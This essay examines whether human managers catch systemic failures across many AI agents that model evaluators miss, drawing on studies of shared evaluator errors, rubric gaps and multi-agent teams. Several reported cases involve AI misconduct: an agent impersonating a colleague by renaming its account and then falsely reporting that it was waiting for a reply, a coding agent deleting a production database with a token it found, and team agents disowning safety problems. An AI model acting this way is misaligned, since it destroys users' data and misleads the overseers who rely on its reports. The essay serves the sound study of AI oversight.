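# Human oversight of many AI agents: whether a human manager can catch systemic failures that a model evaluator misses

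## What does overseeing many AI agents involve?

Human oversight of AI agents means supervising them and correcting them when they go wrong. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps on its own, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. Organisations use agents to write software, process insurance claims and answer customers, and some run many at once. Nobody can read everything that a hundred agents do in a week, so organisations use another AI model for much of the checking. The remaining question is whether a human manager who looks for patterns of failure across the agents finds anything that the checking model misses.

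### Runs, traces and graders

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote beforehand, whereas an agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) makes the same distinction: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An agent may therefore take different routes on two attempts at the same task, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. A trace is the written record of a run, including the agent's steps, its tool calls and their results.

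*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a trace from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was, copy it, and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. A check of the end state would find only that no server was running. Someone reading the trace would also learn why, and that nobody had restored the account's original name.

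*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how teams combine code, AI models and people to grade runs. Code can confirm that a refund exists in a database, but it is poor at judging whether a customer got a clear explanation. For that sort of judgement, teams use a model evaluator, an AI model that grades runs against written evaluation criteria, or a rubric. Engineers also call it an LLM (large language model) judge.

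In an example from Anthropic's guide, a support agent has to refund a frustrated customer and is graded only on two sets of criteria. A model evaluator checks that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and grounded its answer in the policy it had looked up. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and sent a confirmation, that the refund went through and was no more than 100, that the ticket is closed, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns.

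Sometimes a model grades its own work, which is called self-evaluation. It can do this in the same session or in a fresh one, where it has no memory of the work but is still the same model.

### Approving actions and reading for patterns

The human manager is the person who is responsible for a group of agents and can read their traces, stop them and change the criteria. Organisations may struggle to say who that person is. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), James Cook, a senior partner at IBM, gives the example of an agent that explains parental leave policy, calculates an employee's eligibility, suggests a plan and files the request. If the agent makes a mistake, human resources, IT, compliance or whoever owns the process could be responsible.

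Oversight of AI agents includes two different jobs, action approval and pattern review. In action approval, a person consents to a single step before an agent takes it. In pattern review, a person reads traces from many runs together to find failures with a common cause. Approval can stop a harm before it happens, but the approver sees one step at a time, and people who face many requests can start approving out of habit. Pattern review comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it lets the reviewer compare many runs, which neither an approver nor an evaluator grading one run at a time can do.

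Anthropic's guide says that people who read traces catch subtle problems that automated checks miss. It adds that reading takes time, does not scale, covers the work unevenly and gets worse as reviewers tire, and it recommends reading a sample every week. A model evaluator can grade every run, every day, which is more than any person could read, so the main reason to keep a person as well is to look for patterns across runs.

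### One-off and systemic failures

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to Aquino, who interviewed the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for trying out changes) when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider. It searched for an API token, a key that lets one program give commands to another, and used one it found in an unrelated file. The command destroyed the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

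Viewed as a single run, this looks like an agent that guessed wrong, and the agent's own account fits that reading. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane reprints its answer when he asked why it had done it. The agent said it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive command that nobody requested, and had not read Railway's documentation. This was a fair self-evaluation, if late. But the agent didn't mention the token, which Crane had created for managing web domains and which could also delete data, or that Railway's system had carried out the command without asking for confirmation. These omissions are not surprising, since Crane had asked about the agent's conduct, but a reader who stopped there would have blamed the agent without looking for other causes.

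Railway's design explains the rest. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the API carried out any authenticated delete immediately and with no undo, while the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the same action. He adds that narrower tokens existed, but the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), had described in *Postgress volume lost* losing production data through the same command after picking the wrong one of two volumes. That account does not mention an AI agent.

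A failure is systemic if a common cause makes it recur across runs or arise between agents, and one-off if no standing cause would produce it again. The agent's bad guess at PocketOS may have been a one-off, but we can't tell from one deletion. The unguarded delete command was a standing cause, since another agent or a tired engineer could have triggered it later. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane on "systemic failures", but he meant something wider, the practice of connecting agents to live infrastructure before anyone has made the connections safe.

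Human review did not lead to a fix after the earlier report. A Railway employee handled the 13 April report as a support ticket and correctly replied that the command bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay only after the PocketOS deletion.

### A refund desk with 100 agents

Suppose 100 agents, all copies of one model with the same instructions, handle 10,000 refund requests a week for an online shop. A model evaluator grades every run against a rubric much like the one in Anthropic's guide. One manager has ten hours a week to read traces and needs five minutes for each.

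In ten hours, the manager can read 120 traces, which is 1.2% of the week's runs and barely more than one per agent. Reading the traces from every run would take about 833 hours, or a full working week for about 21 people. So the manager cannot usefully act as a second evaluator. Foster treats the oversight of agents as a problem of allocating attention, and here a great deal depends on which 120 traces the manager opens.

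Systemic failures could get past the evaluator here in at least three ways.

The agents and the evaluator may share an error, in which case the evaluator won't catch it. For example, the shop may allow refunds within 30 days of delivery, while the agents count from the order date. If the evaluator also counts from the order date, it will pass every wrongful refusal, and the weekly scores will stay high.

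A harm may also fall outside the criteria. Suppose the agents confirm identity by asking customers for a photograph of their passport, and leave the photographs in the support tickets, where any employee can open them. The rubric requires an identity check, which the agents performed, but it doesn't cover what happens to the photographs.

A failure may also arise between agents. If a customer writes once by chat and once by email, two agents may pick up the messages and each check the payment ledger before the other's refund appears there. The shop then pays twice, although each run meets every criterion on its own. Reading a trace may not help much either. hamel.dev's *Evals FAQ*, a practitioners' guide, defines a trace broadly enough to include every agent in a session, but the chat and the email are separate sessions, so no single trace contains both refunds. The manager would have to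 compare the two traces or think to search the ledger for orders with two refunds, which would be much quicker.

### How much human checking agents get now

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest figures on current practice. It draws on a survey of 306 people building agents and in-depth interviews on 20 cases, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results concern 86 systems in production or pilot use. The paper's summary reports that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation and that 68% run at most ten steps before a human intervenes.

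Both numbers are less certain than they appear. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation, which asked them to tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. The 74% figure represents the 23 who ticked a human method, such as expert review. Their answers show that they used human evaluation, but not that they relied on it "primarily". A standard 95% confidence interval for that share is roughly 57% to 86%, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards their own professional networks. On the same question, 52% reported using a model evaluator, and 39% combined one with human checks.

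The figure for steps comes from 60 answers to Pan and colleagues' question about how many steps a system could take before it needed input from its user. "User" meant anyone who uses the system directly, including customers. A support agent that takes four steps and then waits for the customer's next message would therefore count towards the 68%, although nobody is supervising it. The figure shows that most of these systems worked in short bursts, but not that a responsible person inspected the work after each one.

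The survey is even less informative about pattern review, since none of the human methods it lists involves reading across many runs. The interviews are a little more informative. In production, people mostly served as final verifiers, which is a form of action approval. For instance, an agent that diagnoses faults in live systems recommends a fix, and an engineer carries it out. Every interviewed team that used a model evaluator also had people reviewing its work. The paper describes two projects, one in insurance claims and one in cloud engineering, where the evaluator scores its confidence in each response and experts review the low-confidence cases plus a random share of the high-confidence ones. Reviewing that random share is a random audit, and without it these experts would never see a case in which the evaluator was confident and wrong.

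Newer evidence is mixed. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found that practitioners evaluating products built on language models wanted automated, scalable evaluation but still relied heavily on human judgement, whether their own intuition, users' feedback or an expert's opinion. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent was working on its own for longer. The ten-step figure dates from 2025 and may already be out of date for coding agents in particular.

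### Two versions of the claim

People who defend the manager's role may mean that only a human can catch the systemic failures that a model evaluator misses. Or they may be making the weaker claim that a human has different blind spots from the evaluator, so the two together miss less than the evaluator would alone.

Some cases count against the strong form of the claim. At the refund desk, a search of the ledger would expose the double payments without anyone reading a trace. Wang and colleagues found a real case in a public collection of failed runs, where human annotators had named the agent and the step responsible for each failure. In 26 of 58 runs by one team of agents, a content filter at the model's provider had shut down the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators, who had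 labelled the failures run by run, blamed a different agent in 21 of 25 such runs. The common cause came to light when Claude, which annotated full traces for the study, produced reports that did not fit the researchers' categories. The researchers then counted the crashes with a plain text search. People designed the categories and the search, so the case hardly shows that machines can catch failures that humans never could.

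The weak form requires much less, but it could still be false of a given organisation. A manager who opens only the traces that the evaluator failed will never see a shared error. A manager who reads traces using the rubric may well overlook the passport photographs, as the evaluator did. A manager who does notice them needs the authority to get the practice changed. Otherwise the finding will end up like the 13 April report, which was left in a thread that Railway's system marked as solved.

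## Why would a model evaluator miss a systemic failure?

The evaluator missed the refund desk's three failures for different reasons: a shared error, a missing criterion and a view limited to one run at a time. A better rubric or a wider view would let the evaluator catch some of these failures, which weakens the case for using a human manager to catch them.

### How often two checkers make the same mistake

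Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for shared errors, which they measure by how often two checkers judging the same claims both accept a false one. At the refund desk, the claim would be "this run met the criteria", so accepting a false claim means passing a failed run.

The first checker accepts a share p₁ of the false claims, and the second accepts a share p₂. The rate of shared errors is the share of false claims that both checkers accept. If the checkers erred independently, that rate would be p₁p₂.

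The covariance is the amount by which the average product exceeds p₁p₂. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a number that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 is √(p(1 − p)). Putting these together gives:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two model evaluators each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A correlation of 0.4 between their errors adds 3.6 percentage points (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, where 0.3 is the standard deviation of each evaluator's errors). Both would then accept 4.6% of false claims, more than four times the rate for independent evaluators.

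A person who accepts 30% of false claims, but errs independently of the first model, would be a better partner for it than the second model. The correlation term disappears, so the pair accepts 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, of false claims, compared with 4.6% for the two models. The person is the better partner despite being three times as likely as the second model to accept a false claim, and remains so as long as they accept fewer than 46% of false claims.

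This is the best statistical argument for a human check, but it assumes that both checkers examine every run. Suppose that 500 of the refund desk's 10,000 weekly runs contain a failure and the evaluator passes 50 of them. A manager who reads 120 traces at random will open, on average, fewer than one of those 50, so the manager adds very little as a second grader. The manager's advantage has to come from tracing one discovered failure to its cause and using that cause to find the others.

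An average miss rate can also hide a systemic failure. An evaluator that misses 10% of failures might miss a tenth of every kind, or it might miss every failure of one kind and catch all the rest. The evaluator that counts 30 days from the order date is like the second case, since it passes every refusal that depends on the difference between the two dates. Another evaluator with the same misreading would pass those refusals too, however accurate it is on everything else.

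### Why agreement does not reveal shared errors

An organisation that relies on a model evaluator usually can't use the formula, because it doesn't know which claims are false. It can see only whether its checkers agree. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that if two checkers grade the same work differently, at least one of them must be wrong, even if no one has an answer key. Agreement doesn't show that either checker is right, because two checkers who make the same mistake also give identical grades.

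Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this problem by pairing each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asking each checker about both separately. For example, one pair claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A checker that accepts both claims contradicts itself and must be wrong about one, which is clear without doing the arithmetic. If two checkers both accept both claims, they must share an error. The researchers call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, because the true rate of shared errors can't be lower.

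The actual number of shared errors can be much higher than the floor. A checker may accept the false statement in a pair and reject the true one, which the researchers call a flip. A flip is consistent, so without the answer it looks the same as a correct judgement. In their example, two checkers look at 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true one. The floor includes only those 6 shared errors and leaves out the other 4.

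If an evaluator misreads the refund policy by counting from the order date, its answer would still flip from yes to no when the question changes from whether a refusal followed the policy to whether it broke the policy. A second evaluator with the same misreading would give the same two answers. The consistency floor for this failure would be zero, even though both evaluators were wrong every time. In general, the more consistent a checker is, the less we can learn about its errors from the floor.

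The experiments covered 15 open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets, which included simple factual statements, common misconceptions and questions about short passages. Gorbett and colleagues compared each model's yes-or-no answers with the output of a probe, a simple classifier they trained on the model's internal activations. Because the models tended to answer yes too often, the researchers adjusted the threshold for the models' answers so that the rate of yes answers matched the probes' rate.

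After that adjustment, two models' answers shared an error on 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for one type of probe. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

On three of the four datasets where the floor could be calculated, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the floor established only that at least 2% to 11% was. A team could still use the floor as a low-effort warning, since a positive floor proves that its evaluators share errors, but a floor of zero doesn't rule out shared errors.

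### Different model families and larger panels

Choosing an evaluator from a different developer may help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer. But it also found more correlation among the more accurate models, so an evaluator that is both accurate and prone to different errors may be harder to find.

Gorbett and colleagues used the probes to measure how much changing family helps. With one type of probe, moving from pairs within a family to pairs across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The gain was so small because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest came from the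 p₁p₂ term, which depends on accuracy.

Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to measure a particular pair on examples with known answers than to assume that two brands are independent.

These figures may make model evaluators look better than they are. In the experiments, two models judged fixed claims that neither had written. At the refund desk, one model grades work that another model, or a copy of itself, produced. The researchers warn that errors may be more correlated in that setting, though they did not test this. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current evaluator would do.

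Adding more evaluators runs into the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. If n votes have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent votes. The panel therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent voters:

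effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more would hardly help, because at this correlation the figure cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.456.

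All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%). If judges with the same accuracy had made errors independently, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. An organisation that sent only split votes to a human would have missed those errors.

The kind of judge may not matter much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, make correlated errors.

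However, unanimous verdicts can be reliable even when the number of effective votes is low. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported particular facts, such as a laptop stand's colour. The 21 judges had an error correlation of 0.36 and only about 2.6 effective votes, much like Kohli's panel. Yet when an expert audited 100 of their unanimous verdicts, none needed changing.

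The task was probably easier, and as a further check, every audited verdict matched the label the product generator had assigned. Zero errors in 100 is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, which at the refund desk could mean 300 bad runs a week with a single cause. But the result shows that a manager can't predict from correlation alone how often a panel will be wrong, because that also depends on how hard the work is.

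### Criteria that nobody wrote

Even a perfectly accurate evaluator would have accepted the passport photographs if it graded only what its rubric listed. As *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) puts it, "an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". Gaps can persist because people tend to write a rubric once and then, according to *RubricCraft* (2026), treat it as correct. People's criteria tend to change as they read outputs (criteria drift), but this doesn't happen when nobody reads them.

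*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an example from a company's own product, an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A model evaluator graded test conversations on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. Human reviewers read the full transcripts and recorded only problems that recurred, so their list of 30 patterns is close to a list of systemic failures. Half of the patterns were in areas the evaluator's rubric had no category for, such as keeping track of the cart, waiting for the customer's confirmation before ordering, and handling allergies.

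The evaluator often recognised these problems. It added an optional free-text note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. According to a keyword search, 114 of those notes described a fault in the cart or the confirmation step. The evaluator marked down 113 of those 114 conversations for brand voice, apparently because no other category was loose enough to fit the fault.

The notes had no effect. The system's pass-or-fail verdict did not depend on the rubric scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. All 220 conversations passed.

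The human reviewers found problems that the evaluation system missed, although the model inside it had detected many of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and connecting them to the verdict. This would take little effort, but they haven't tested it, and they expect it to help more with labelling known faults than with detecting faults that develop over several turns. Their evidence comes from one product, and the test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

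The free-text field could also help at the refund desk. An evaluator instructed to report anything else that looks wrong might well mention the photographs, but it can't decide what the shop is willing to accept. The shop has to choose between keeping the photographs, which might help in a later fraud dispute, and deleting them, which would protect customers.

A rubric can include two criteria without saying which takes priority when they conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six open-weight judges on 1,345 comparisons in which each option was better on some criteria, with a rule that they should defer in such cases. Without step-by-step reasoning, the judges still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the comparisons, depending on the judge. A manager who looked only at the resulting grades would not know that the criteria had conflicted.

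### Failures that no single run contains

An evaluator can't detect a failure from evidence it never receives. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated support desk. A script handled refunds correctly, and the researcher inserted a single fault into copies of the runs. Some faults, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so it did no better than guessing.

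When Mohammadi then showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself, and missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi had added to the end.

The same reasoning applies to the double payments. The chat trace is the same whether or not another agent is also paying the refund by email, so no evaluator or person, however capable, can detect a double payment from that trace alone.

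Failures can also arise between agents working together, because each one treats the overall result as another agent's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with cost or popularity. In the most detailed test, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

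Each team had one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap did not simply grow with capability. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A manager can therefore infer little about a team of agents from the good safety record of a single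 one.

To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts of every agent in a run. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Some agents that did notice a problem ignored it, explained it away or said it was another agent's responsibility. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of why bystanders in a crowd fail to help.

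On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference was 4 points. This is good evidence for their explanation but not proof, because they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. The explanation fits the recommender task much less well, because the same adjustment reduced the gap there only from 12 points to 10.

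The researchers tried giving the coders a group chat, requiring each coder to get a reviewer's approval, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. None of these remedies reliably closed the gap. Review was unreliable even when the reviewers were told to consider the whole system.

The best results came from making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the project manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, the combination raised the teams' scores by 32 points, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the specification alone. On the recommender, it recovered about 9 of the 12 points, while the safety lead alone made almost no difference.

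The failure of review is relevant here because approving each part of the work is similar to having an evaluator grade each run. An evaluator could pass all eight coders for doing what the project manager asked, and the software would still miss patients. The study suggests that somebody has to be responsible for the work as a whole and have the power to change it. It doesn't show that this has to be a human manager, since Srinivasan and colleagues didn't include one and the safety lead that helped was an AI agent. The researchers tested only Claude models, on tasks with deliberately incompatible goals, so the size of the effect in ordinary work is uncertain.

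### Do people make the same mistakes as models?

The worked example assumed that the person's errors were independent of the model's. This is probably too optimistic, because some cases are hard for both, and the same misleading record may lead both to the wrong conclusion.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with physicians on 2,133 written medical cases. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Two models agreed with each other more than a model and a physician did, especially when both were wrong. Combining physicians with models gave better results than either group alone, which the researchers attribute to physicians and models making different errors.

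People and models can make different errors without those errors being independent, however. Physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases overall, but in 62% to 70% of the cases that a model had missed. Putting these figures into the formula gives an error correlation of about 0.3, which would change the worked example considerably. The table keeps the evaluator's miss rate at 10% and the person's at 30%, and varies only the correlation between their errors.

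| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of the evaluator's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 7.1% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 8.5% | 15% |

The person is a better partner than the second model only if the correlation is below about 0.12. At 0.3, the second model would be clearly better. The 0.3 figure can't be assumed to apply to a refund desk, because the study involved diagnosis rather than reading traces and used models from 2024 or earlier. But the case for replacing a second evaluator with a less accurate person depends on the person's errors being nearly independent of the first model's, which an organisation would have to measure.

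The weaker claim, that a person and an evaluator together miss less than the evaluator alone, is much easier to support. Even if their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the pair passes 7.1% of false claims, compared with 10% for the evaluator alone. At these miss rates, the person would catch none of the evaluator's misses only if the correlation reached about 0.51, the highest value mathematically possible.

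*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of benefit in a task where the models were better than the people. Neuroscientists and language models had to tell the real summary of a study from an altered one. Adding a human improved every team of models, and a human with one model did better than two models.

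There are two reasons for caution. All three models were versions of Llama 2, so the teams without humans had little variety. The researchers also avoided the strongest models, because a person has little to add to a far better model's work. As evaluators improve, people may have little to add to ordinary grading. If so, the value of a human check will depend more on catching failures for which the evaluator has no criterion or evidence.

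### Could an evaluator read every trace at once?

An organisation need not limit its evaluator to one run at a time. The Claude model in the *Aligning AI Teams* study read the transcripts of a whole team. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an AI agent analysed 800 research runs separately, with access to the code, logs and data files. The researchers then pooled its findings to count how often each kind of failure occurred, which could reveal a recurring problem. An evaluator with a search tool could look for orders with two refunds, and other models can search large collections of traces for patterns that nobody has named.

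This objection largely succeeds against the argument that an evaluator misses systemic failures because it sees only one run at a time. If the manager's only advantage is access to more traces, the organisation can give the same traces to the evaluator, which will read them faster.

Seeing more traces is less certain to help when the evaluator shares the agents' error. An evaluator that also counts from the order date could read all 10,000 traces and report that the agents had applied the policy consistently. But the traces might include dozens of customers complaining that their parcel had arrived only last week. Fifty such complaints might lead the evaluator, or a person, to recheck the policy, even though a single one would be easy to dismiss. The extra traces help only if they contain evidence of the mistake and the reader takes it seriously.

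### What better design can fix

Teams choose to show a model evaluator one run at a time because this is simple and cheap, and they can change it without involving a human reader.

Missing criteria are partly a design choice. The coffee company could have added a category for allergies, and it could have made the verdict depend on the evaluator's notes. But no team can list every harm in advance, and a person who grades strictly by the rubric has the same limit. Someone also has to decide what the organisation wants when two criteria conflict. A model can propose an answer, but the organisation is still responsible for the decision.

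Shared errors are the hardest of the three to eliminate. Better models make them rarer, and a well-chosen second evaluator may catch some, but agreement between the checkers can't show that none remain. For that, the organisation needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same judgement, such as runs with known answers, a customer's complaint or a reviewer who reads the policy for themselves. Software can also provide this evidence. Once somebody had thought to check which date the agents were using, a script could compare every refusal with the delivery records and find all the wrongful ones in seconds.

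## How well do model evaluators match people and known answers?

Researchers can measure an evaluator's errors by giving it work that has known answers or that experts have already graded. Model evaluators do well when the task has a definite answer. They do much worse when it leaves room for judgement, but so do people, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Credit for shared wrong answers

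In June 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks from the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time.

The researchers then used the most accurate model from each provider as an evaluator. The evaluator had no answer key, so another model's answer counted as correct if it matched the evaluator's own.

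Suppose an evaluator marks answers correct when they match its own. It is right on 80 of 100 questions, a weaker model is right on 60, and both are right on 55, so both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 15, the weaker model scores 55 + 9 = 64, which is 4 more than it got right. Suppose a stronger model is right on 90, including 75 that the evaluator also gets right. Both are wrong on 5, and if they give the same wrong answer to 3 of those, the stronger model scores 75 + 3 = 78, which is 12 fewer than it got right.

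Every evaluator in the study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A manager who replaced the refund desk's agents with better ones might therefore see little improvement in the scores, or even a drop.

These evaluators never read the other models' answers, however, and a good explanation might have changed their verdicts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested evaluators that did read them. They put 8,707 hard questions to 39 models in two forms, with and without multiple-choice options. Nine evaluators judged the free-text answers without a key, while the multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model really was and how closely it resembled each evaluator. The measure of resemblance was:

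similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they always agree. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

The more a model resembled the evaluator, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models resemble each other by giving the same right answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was lowest for the larger evaluators. One evaluator from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

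Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and later work also found that models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities and found an error correlation of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest.

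The evidence that evaluators favour models from their own family is weaker. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study that found this preference in rubric grading, but *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of it among its evaluators. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that an evaluator may approve its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. A fair test would compare how often an evaluator approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves equally bad answers from a similarly capable model.

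### Different designs, the same errors

An organisation might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing an evaluator that works differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this in September and October 2026 with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It compared them with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgements, each of which applied one criterion to one piece of work. People had already graded all the work, which included chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbots' replies to health questions.

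The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of work, 84 in total. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these items (96.0%). To see how much of this agreement was coincidence, the researchers checked how often each language model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human grade. From those rates, they expected 50.3% agreement. For the Decider's most confident errors, agreement was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

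Confident errors may be an extreme sample. The language models still repeated Jev's answer more often than expected across all of its errors on the same seven sets, by 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the set.

The models may have been right and the human grades wrong. This is a serious possibility because, on the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. It is less plausible for the health replies, which physicians graded. The researchers examined 12 of Jev's confident errors there, and the physicians were unanimous on 11. The language models repeated Jev's error in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10. The Decider's results were weaker. The physicians were unanimous on all 12 of its confident errors, and the language models repeated them in 16 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 9 expected. Both samples are small, but they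 show that models can agree on an answer that every physician rejected.

Combining the evaluators did not help much. The median verdict of the three language models matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 confident errors. When the researchers switched to each company's more expensive model, the repeat rate fell only slightly, to 94.8%. A team that sent human reviewers only the cases its evaluator was unsure about would miss these errors.

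An evaluator with a different design may still help in some cases. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that language models tended to misclassify the same documents, while RoBERTa, an older kind of text classifier, made different mistakes.

### What a maintainer sees that a test does not

In software, automated tests and human experts routinely check the same work, so their judgments can be compared. A developer who wants to change an open-source project submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, instead counts a change as correct if it passes automated tests.

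METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes, and METR used that rate as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

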